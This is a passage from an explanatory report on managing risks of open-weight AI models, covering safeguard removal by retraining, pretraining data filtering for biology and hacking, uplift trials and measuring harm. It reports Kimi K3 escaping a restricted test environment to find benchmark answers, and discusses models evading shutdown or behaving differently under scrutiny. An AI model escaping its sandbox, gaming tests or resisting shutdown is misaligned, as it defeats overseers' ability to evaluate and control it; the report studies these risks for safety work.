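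Officials should set a review date when they adopt a restriction. If the shortest plausible delay to the capability's spread is three months, the first review should come before then. Commey suggests that some events should also trigger a review: a new foreign open model, a large fall in running costs, the removal of a model's safeguards, or a failure by defenders to install the protection they promised. Tse and colleagues add that developers should periodically assess several releases together, because each may add little risk while the total becomes substantial. At each review, officials should drop the restriction if it no longer delays anyone dangerous, and keep the defences that still work without it.

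## Alignment work when a model cannot be recalled

Unlike officials, who can revise a restriction every few months, a developer cannot revise copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. This changes alignment, the work of getting an AI model to act as intended. With a closed model, some of that work happens after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have withdrawn the faulty one.

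Once a model's weights are published, anyone who downloads them can retrain the model for their own purposes. The developer's alignment work is therefore weak protection against a determined criminal, but it still benefits the much larger number of people who want the model to behave well.

### Which safeguards survive publication

A safeguard can be in the developer's service, in the model's weights, or in the world around the model.

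| Where the safeguard is | Examples | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's service | Monitoring, blocked requests, withdrawal of the model | Users who run their own copies can do without it |
| The weights, as trained behaviour | Refusing dangerous requests, honesty | Lasts until someone retrains the model |
| The weights, as missing knowledge | No training on dangerous biology | Lasts until someone supplies the knowledge |
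| The world | Screening of DNA orders, software updates | Unaffected |

A developer can publish monitoring software along with the weights. That helps a company that wants to run the model responsibly, but other users can switch the software off. Removing trained behaviour takes more effort, but many people have done it. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper counted some 7,000 models on the Hugging Face website that people had deliberately modified to have no safeguards.

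Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Companies often train an open model further on their own documents, and this alone can weaken its refusals. Even a developer that trusts all its users therefore has a reason to want safeguards that last.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when its developer trains it on an enormous collection of text. Later training teaches it to be helpful and to refuse certain requests, but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Someone who removes the refusals can therefore use that knowledge.

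A developer can remove documents on a dangerous subject from the training data before pretraining begins. The model then has no hidden knowledge of the subject to recover. Anyone who wants to add that knowledge must collect suitable texts and train the model on them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this on biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models had the same design and amount of training, but the researchers filtered the text differently for each.

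The filter began with a list of terms taken from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this check, and the strictest filter discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small AI classifier rechecked the suspect documents from the last stage of training and cleared nearly half of them. A word list alone evidently discards a lot of harmless biology. The classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

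The researchers then tested the models on biology that experts consider related to biological threats but not dangerous in itself. A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version in which the model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

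The most important test was whether further training could undo the effect of the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, and the models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That is over ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the added safeguards used for comparison.

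300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training. The researchers accept that someone able to do a little retraining could probably do more, so they put more hope in the difficulty of getting the right texts. Another team spent over $200,000 making the research collection they used and its test questions, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

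That would stop most amateurs, but once one well-funded group has assembled the texts or restored a model's knowledge, it can share the result as easily as any other file.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that a user gives it. The filtered models answered well when the researchers showed them a passage containing the answer. Adding another kind of safeguard helped, but no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried. They point out that a person who can already find the right passage may not gain much from the model. But human experts search for information better than novices do, and according to Casper and colleagues, nobody has directly tested whether large models with more expertise also search better.

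The experiment is good evidence that filtering can work, but it does not show how well it would work on a leading model. The models were small and not especially capable for their size, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. Casper and colleagues also mention that a filter applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, so the details of the filtering method seem to matter.

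### How much filtering changed Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot filtered the training data of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the model. Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the model had become steadily better at hacking during training. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model improves by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

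Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted how many it could turn into working attacks within three attempts. A version trained without the filtering succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version succeeded on 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3%. K3 was capable for its time, since CAISI had found it better at such work than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June.

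Without filtering, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but an attacker who fails with one flaw can usually try another.

The effect on attackers was probably even smaller. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so anyone who could use either model lost at most 4.8 points (90.5 − 85.7).

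One likely reason the filtering did so little is that it came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with more training, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues had trained from scratch.

The other reason is that hacking is hard to separate from programming. A model that can work out why a program crashes already has much of the skill needed to exploit the crash. A developer can remove documents about dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, but nobody would buy a programming model that couldn't find bugs. We can't tell from Moonshot's comparison which reason matters more. To find out, somebody would have to train a leading model from scratch without security material, which would be very expensive.

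According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports Moonshot's claim that the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule is better than none, and few developers have published a comparison with and without filtering. But the rule sets no upper limit, because the permitted level of danger rises whenever a closed model improves. It also compares only the models' abilities, not their safeguards. An open model slightly worse at hacking than a closed one may be far more useful to a criminal, because nobody monitors its use.

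Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. Shortly before the announcement, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software.

### Resistance to modification and the other open problems

Another approach is to train a finished model so that later changes are less likely to remove its safeguards. Progress has been poor. Researchers often report that their methods survive thousands of examples of hostile retraining, but Casper and colleagues found that when other teams test such methods, the best last only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to make the model less fluent or less knowledgeable. Since enough retraining can undo any safeguard, the practical aim is to make retraining too slow or expensive for most people.

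Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems for developers of open-weight models, in five groups.

| Stage | What researchers still need to find out |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Which dangers filtering works against; how to filter many languages and very large collections; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
| Training | How to remove knowledge so that it stays removed; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information it looks up |
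| Testing | How to build reliable tests of modified models; which modifications show the worst case; which attacks and defences are most informative to test; how to test thousands of models |
| Releasing in stages | How to keep part of a model private without others reconstructing it; how to do so cheaply; whether special hardware or encryption can help |
| Tracing models | How to mark a model so that the mark survives changes; how to tell which model another came from; how to prove what training a model had |

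O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on false biology, expecting this to make the true facts harder to learn. The false documents often raised the models' scores instead, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with the subject.

Testing deserves priority because without it nobody can tell whether a new safeguard works. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, but only gpt-oss came with published tests of a deliberately modified version. None mentioned training to resist modification, staged release or methods of tracing copies. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it, but then users and governments cannot rely on it.

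### Should safety researchers help open developers?

Casper thinks alignment researchers should work on open models, because powerful ones appear every few weeks and most safety methods were developed around closed ones. Open developers also help safety research. After DeepSeek published R1, researchers outside the big companies could do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

The main objection is that help might make a developer more willing to publish a dangerous model. Suppose that the developer would publish with probability q without help and q′ with it, and that the researchers' safeguards prevent a share s of the resulting harm. Leaving aside the benefits of publication, helping reduces expected harm if

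(1 − s) × q′ < q

If s is 10% and the developer was already 50% likely to publish, helping does more harm than good once it raises that probability above about 56%. With the same s, helping a developer that was already more than 90% likely to publish reduces expected harm even if publication becomes certain. Researchers should therefore be quite willing to help a company that publishes all its models, and more careful with one that is still deciding.

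Safety researchers who help a company release an open-weight model should also ask it to publish what it learns about modified versions, so that their help does more than improve its reputation. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. They also object that OpenAI's standard moves as other models improve, and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. Shared standards would solve part of this problem, and safety researchers are well placed to help write them.

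### Can many well-aligned models offset a few misused ones?

Moonshot argues that open weights improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old programs that hardly anyone checks. This argument is reasonable for computer security, where one person with a well-behaved model can find a flaw and the fix can protect everyone who installs it. Open models can also help defenders whose requests a closed model would refuse.

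Using aligned models to defend against misused ones works less well where defence is harder than attack. Protection against someone who uses a modified copy to make a virus depends on whether honest assistants are helping people who can screen DNA orders, detect an outbreak or develop a treatment, and whether those people can act quickly enough. A million other people using the assistants to plan lessons and write letters does not add to that protection. Better alignment makes the assistants more reliable, but it does not supply the staff needed to act on their help, such as hospital workers to install software updates.

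### Models that pursue aims of their own

Besides deliberate misuse, researchers worry about loss of control, in which a capable model pursues an aim nobody gave it and people cannot stop it. A milder, related problem has already appeared in an open-weight model. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a restricted test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. The escape was a way to score well on the test, so it is not evidence that K3 had aims of its own. But its testers had not intended that method, and no malicious user was involved.

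As models spread, loss of control differs from misuse in ways that make alignment both more useful and harder to do without. A criminal wants to remove a model's safeguards, whereas hardly anyone wants a model that works against them. If a developer aligns an open model well, most users will therefore try to keep it that way. But far more people are careless than malicious. If each organisation running a model had a one in 10,000 chance of setting it up so badly that it caused a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident among n independent organisations would be

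1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

This is about 0.1% for ten organisations and 63% for 10,000.

The calculation overstates the risk from some faults and understates it from others, because copies of a model are not independent. All the unmodified copies benefit if the weights contain no dangerous tendency, but a tendency that is present may appear in thousands of places at once, and the developer cannot recall any of the copies.

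Filtering is also less likely to help with a model's aims than with its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had much more success with filtering than other teams that had tried to remove toxic text. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as being toxic, complying with harmful requests or following a set of principles. If they are right, a developer cannot produce a well-intentioned model just by deleting stories about bad ones. Filtering could still limit the damage, since a model that knows little about hacking would find it harder to escape human control. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with an 81% success rate, offers little of that protection.

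Toner limits her case for adaptation to misuse by people, because societies have never had to adapt to machines that might act against them. Adaptation normally depends on seeing what went wrong and trying again. Unlike a software flaw, a capable model might change its behaviour when defenders start looking for problems, and one early failure could be too serious to recover from.

The most reassuring argument is that the systems most able to overpower people will probably appear first at a few companies with enormous computing clusters. Efforts to keep such systems under control can then focus on those companies for some time, even after restrictions on older models have failed. Governments would have only a few developers to supervise, and those developers could test each system before publishing it or giving it much freedom.

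The protection that stronger closed models offer against an open model depends on what makes the open model dangerous. If the danger comes from being more capable than everything else, an open model released several months behind the frontier will face stronger models that can help people contain it. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to copy itself and avoid being shut down, every later open model at that level poses the same danger. Stronger closed models might still help find runaway copies, but finding them all could require watching private computers around the world, which many governments would not permit and many people would consider a serious harm in itself.

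Closed developers may have only months to work out how to align a dangerous model before others can publish the weights of a similar one. What they learn will be more useful if other developers can train it into their own models. A company that controls its model mainly by monitoring it will have little to offer a developer that publishes its weights, because users can turn the monitoring off.

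## What can be learned about harm after a technology has spread

The few months before an open-weight model matches a closed one are also a good time to collect evidence about harm. Once almost everybody can use a technology, researchers have trouble finding non-users to compare with users. They can still learn a good deal, but usually about narrower questions.

### How diffusion changes the evidence

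To measure a technology's effects, researchers want to compare people who have it with similar people who don't. As the technology spreads, the second group shrinks and becomes less like the first. When 95% of households have the internet, the other 5% are probably older, poorer or more remote, so a difference in crime between the two groups is weak evidence of the internet's effect on crime.

This has already happened among penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission and report the weaknesses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, surveyed 167 people with experience of this work, and 159 of them had used AI tools for it in the previous year. An experimenter can take AI away from some of these people, but somebody who loses a familiar assistant may be out of practice and do worse than somebody who never had one.

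The technology also changes while researchers study it. Four leading AI models came out during one eight-week trial in 2025, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. By the time researchers publish their results, most users have moved on to something newer.

Funders and journals also turn to other subjects when nobody expects a decision to depend on the answer, as one journal did with the dispute over file sharing and record sales. Agencies may stop collecting a figure or change how they collect it, which leaves later researchers without a consistent data series.

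### More reports without more offences

The spread of a technology can change how much harm is reported to the authorities. Suppose 10,000 people in a region are victims of some offence each year. Before the internet arrives, 20% of them tell the police, who record 2,000 offences. Afterwards an online form makes reporting easier, and 24% tell the police. Recorded offences rise by 20%, to 2,400, although the true number has not changed.

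If R is the number of recorded offences, T the true number and s the share that victims report, then

R = s × T

The police know only how many offences are recorded. That number rises by a fifth if the share of offences reported rises by a fifth, but also if the true number of offences does, and a researcher with only police records cannot tell which happened. A change in reporting can also hide a real increase. If true offences rose by 20% while the share reported fell from 24% to 20%, the recorded number would not change.

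| | Before the internet | Afterwards, if only reporting changes | Afterwards, if offences rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| True offences | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Share reported | 20% | 24% | 20% |
| Recorded offences | 2,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Victims treated in hospital | 500 | 500 | 600 |

A survey can measure T and s directly by asking a random sample of adults whether they have been victims and whether they told the police. But a sample of 10,000 adults would include only about 100 victims, of whom roughly 20 would have gone to the police before the internet and 24 afterwards. Chance could easily produce that difference. For an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 170,000 respondents in each survey, including about 1,700 victims.

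A less expensive method is to use a count that does not depend on victims reporting the offence, such as hospital records. Suppose 5% of victims need hospital treatment. If offences had risen by a fifth, hospitals would have treated about 600 victims instead of 500, an increase that would be hard to attribute to chance. Hospital records cover only the most serious cases, so researchers should also examine the 400 additional police reports. If most came through the online form or described offences from years earlier, easier reporting would be the likelier explanation.

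This problem is worse for records of AI misuse, because somebody must notice the harm, work out that AI was involved and report it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on incident records up to August 2026 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It describes rapid growth in criminal misuse, with strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud. The OECD finds its incidents largely through news reports, so some of the recorded growth may come from journalists' interest in AI. The records could later understate misuse if AI becomes so ordinary a part of fraud that nobody bothers to mention it.

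### Evidence that diffusion creates

Technologies rarely reach everyone at once, and researchers can use the gaps. If one region gets broadband a year before another, they can compare how much some harm changed in each:

effect = change in the early region − change in the late region

If harm rises from 100 to 130 cases in the region that got the technology early and from 100 to 110 in the region that got it late, the estimated effect is 20 cases. This estimate is right only if the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is easier to believe when an engineering accident decided which region went first than when the region with the keenest customers did. The comparison also ends when the late region catches up, so it cannot detect a harm that takes ten years to develop. The estimate can also be wrong for harms that cross borders, such as online fraud, because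 the offenders may live in one region and the victims in the other.

Open-weight models offer little variation of this kind, because a developer publishes the weights to the whole world on the same day. Language, hardware and national rules still affect who uses the models, but countries that differ in those ways also differ in many other ways.

Researchers can use an outage to find a service's immediate effects, because it removes the service from all users at an unplanned time. They cannot use it to find slow effects, such as the loss of a skill, and users who expect the service back the next day may simply wait. This method works for closed models but not open ones, because the copies of an open model never all fail at once.

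A late restriction shows the effect of taking a technology away from people who have already used it, not the effect of never having had it. Someone who learned to write malicious software with a chatbot's help still knows how after the chatbot is gone. Governments also tend to impose restrictions after an unusually bad year, when the harm might have fallen anyway. Users usually have alternatives, too. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos in June 2026, its customers could turn to other companies' models, so a fall in misuse that month would at most have measured the misuse those two models added.

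Researchers can also create variation by giving a particular product to some people at random. Liu, Sweet and colleagues did this with 2,379 students at an American university after chatbots had become common, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students without the tutor could presumably still use ChatGPT, so this is an estimate of the effect of adding one product when chatbots were already available, not of how AI as a whole has affected learning.

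### Marginal risk in six steps

For an open-weight model, too, the useful comparison is with what people could do anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea of marginal risk into a procedure with six steps:

1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources.
2. Describe how serious the threat is without open models.
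3. Describe how well existing defences cope with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to it.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had made misuse worse, though their conclusions may still be correct.

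"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", published in early 2024, assessed how much risk open models added for two threats. It found considerable added risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an adapted open model let someone with no skill make them of a chosen person on an ordinary laptop, and several incidents had already caused clear harm. It found low added risk for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and no criminals were known to have succeeded with an open model. Open models can now build complete attacks without human help, so the second judgement is out of date, but the paper's steps for assessing added risk are still a sensible way to revise it.

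The measured effect of a release depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose each new open model makes 5% more people capable of some attack than the previous one did. Each developer can truthfully say its release added little, but after ten releases the number of capable people has grown by 63%, since 1.05^10 ≈ 1.63. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up in this way. Analysts should also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine alone.

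Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not weigh a model's risks against its benefits. It also cannot assess a threat that nobody has thought of.

### Does AI help people do dangerous things?

The best evidence for the fourth step comes from trials that give AI to some people and only the internet to others. On written tasks, AI helps novices a great deal. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. The increase in the success rate is less than 4.7-fold. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have.

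In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With AI, they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests both groups took. The AI models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices could probably have used them better. Only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to others.

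Laboratory work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week study in the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

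So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a large effect. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The people with AI got further through most of the procedures. In a combined analysis that Hong and colleagues devised afterwards, AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

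One explanation was that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot cannot teach. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another by reading the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 (21%) completed the task. But many of the 56 had also ordered wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the manual work could have been as high as 41%.

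The AI had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well show a larger effect. The reanalysis cannot show how much larger, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better in the laboratory.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased Amazon model and some with only the internet. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used AI. Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that AI would count as material help only if it raised at least one rating by a tenth of its scale, and by more than chance would explain. It had to do this both for people starting from scratch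 and for people revising a plan.

Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the limit on a second test. The standard was demanding, and each group had only about 45 people per type of weapon, so failing to meet it does not mean that AI gave no help. In all four fields, experts rated some of the AI's instructions as good as an expert's, so people with good instructions evidently do not always produce a much better plan.

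In cybersecurity the benefit is clearer. Yu and colleagues paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing and gave one member of each pair an AI assistant running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model. In eight hours, the people with AI made 15.3 valid findings on average, compared with 5.6 for those without it. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI got results on the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The AI working alone never got in, so it still needed a person's direction.

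Fifteen of the participants with AI also probed systems outside the limits they were given, compared with two of those without it. AI therefore increased unauthorised testing even among people who were not trying to do harm. However, the participants were not chosen as novices, and most of those without AI were probably working without a tool they normally use, so the trial may overstate how much AI adds for somebody who never relied on it.

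### What logs reveal, and for which models

Trials can measure what people are able to do with AI, but not how criminals use it. For closed models, the developer's logs can provide some of that evidence by recording what a person asked, how the model replied, whether a safeguard intervened and whether the person tried again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes, partly from evidence provided by AI companies, that criminals and groups linked to governments are using AI in cyberattacks.

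Logs record only the conversation, so researchers can rarely tell from them whether an attack succeeded. Logs can also be ambiguous because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, a person who asks a model to find flaws in a program may be trying to attack the program or protect it. But researchers can still learn a good deal from logs. Rodriguez and colleagues could distinguish bad advice from poor execution only because the original researchers had kept the conversations.

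Nobody has a comparable record for open models, because by default their developers do not see how people use them. Companies that host these models know which ones their customers use and could publish totals, but anyone who wants to hide their use can avoid these companies.

Evidence of harm from open models comes mostly from incidents in which something revealed which model was used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* links open models to many cases of misuse, during a steep rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks and sexual images. The images are easier to document because they are themselves evidence. Somebody who uses an open model at home to find a flaw in a hospital's software may leave no trace of which model they used. The known incidents are therefore a minimum, and any difference between the totals for open and closed models would partly reflect differences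 in logging.

### The evidence dilemma

AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect, so governments have to make decisions with incomplete evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may impose rules that are useless or even harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is most serious for catastrophic risks, because direct evidence of these would require a catastrophe to happen. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from tests of models and expert judgement.

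Waiting for evidence is often less informative than it sounds. While a government waits, people who could have formed a comparison group start using AI. If nobody measures anything in the meantime, the government may know little more than when it started, and it will have fewer options. This is a reason to start measuring early, which is usually far cheaper than restricting early.

METR proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, alongside quick tests of every new model. If a trial then finds that a closed model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can strengthen the safeguards. METR limits this proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. For an open-weight model, the trial has to come before publication, which is difficult mainly because trials take so long to organise. The laboratory trial took four people over a year to organise and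 cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading set of biology test questions.

### What to record before a release

The most valuable measurement is how well people do without the new model. Before the laboratory trial, experts disagreed about how many novices could manage such work unaided. They now have a rough figure to compare with later trials. A government could set a similar baseline for a crime by combining police figures with a victim survey and hospital records while the technology is still rare. Open weights help in one respect, because researchers can keep a copy of a model and test it beside its successors years later.

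Researchers should also register their measures and predictions before seeing any results. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core laboratory tasks. Because those predictions were on record, they could not easily claim afterward to have expected the outcome.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. A developer could similarly commit in advance by naming, before a trial begins, the result that would stop it from publishing the weights. Commey's analysis suggests also measuring, separately, how much misuse a safeguard deters and how much legitimate work it obstructs.

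Incident reports should include when the harm happened, when it was reported, and how it came to light. These details help distinguish an increase in harm from an increase in reporting. The reports should also include which model was involved, how it was identified, and whether the user had modified it. Agencies need to start collecting this information before the model is released, or they will have nothing to compare later reports with.

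A developer can also stagger access on purpose. If 200 hospital software teams want a new model, for example, the developer can give it to 100 chosen by lottery and to the rest three months later. The difference in how many flaws the two groups fix during those three months is a fair estimate of how much the model helps defenders. The developer could not measure misuse this way, because that would require giving a dangerous model to randomly chosen criminals.

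Staggering access for research has drawbacks. The second group spends three months with flaws it might have fixed, and attackers may find another model sooner than defenders do. With Commey's illustrative rates, 70% of defenders (e^(−0.70 × 0.5)) would still have no adequate substitute after six months, compared with 62% of sophisticated adversaries. If a rival published a similar model halfway through, the comparison would be spoiled and the second group would have gained very little by waiting.

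A lottery for early access is easiest to defend when some users already have to wait. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies first, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.3. Choosing some of those early users at random would not have delayed the release. Teams with urgent problems could skip the lottery, though this would make the experiment slightly smaller. If the developer could serve everyone at once and the model posed little danger, making anyone wait just to create a comparison group would be hard to justify, and researchers would have to rely on the baseline.
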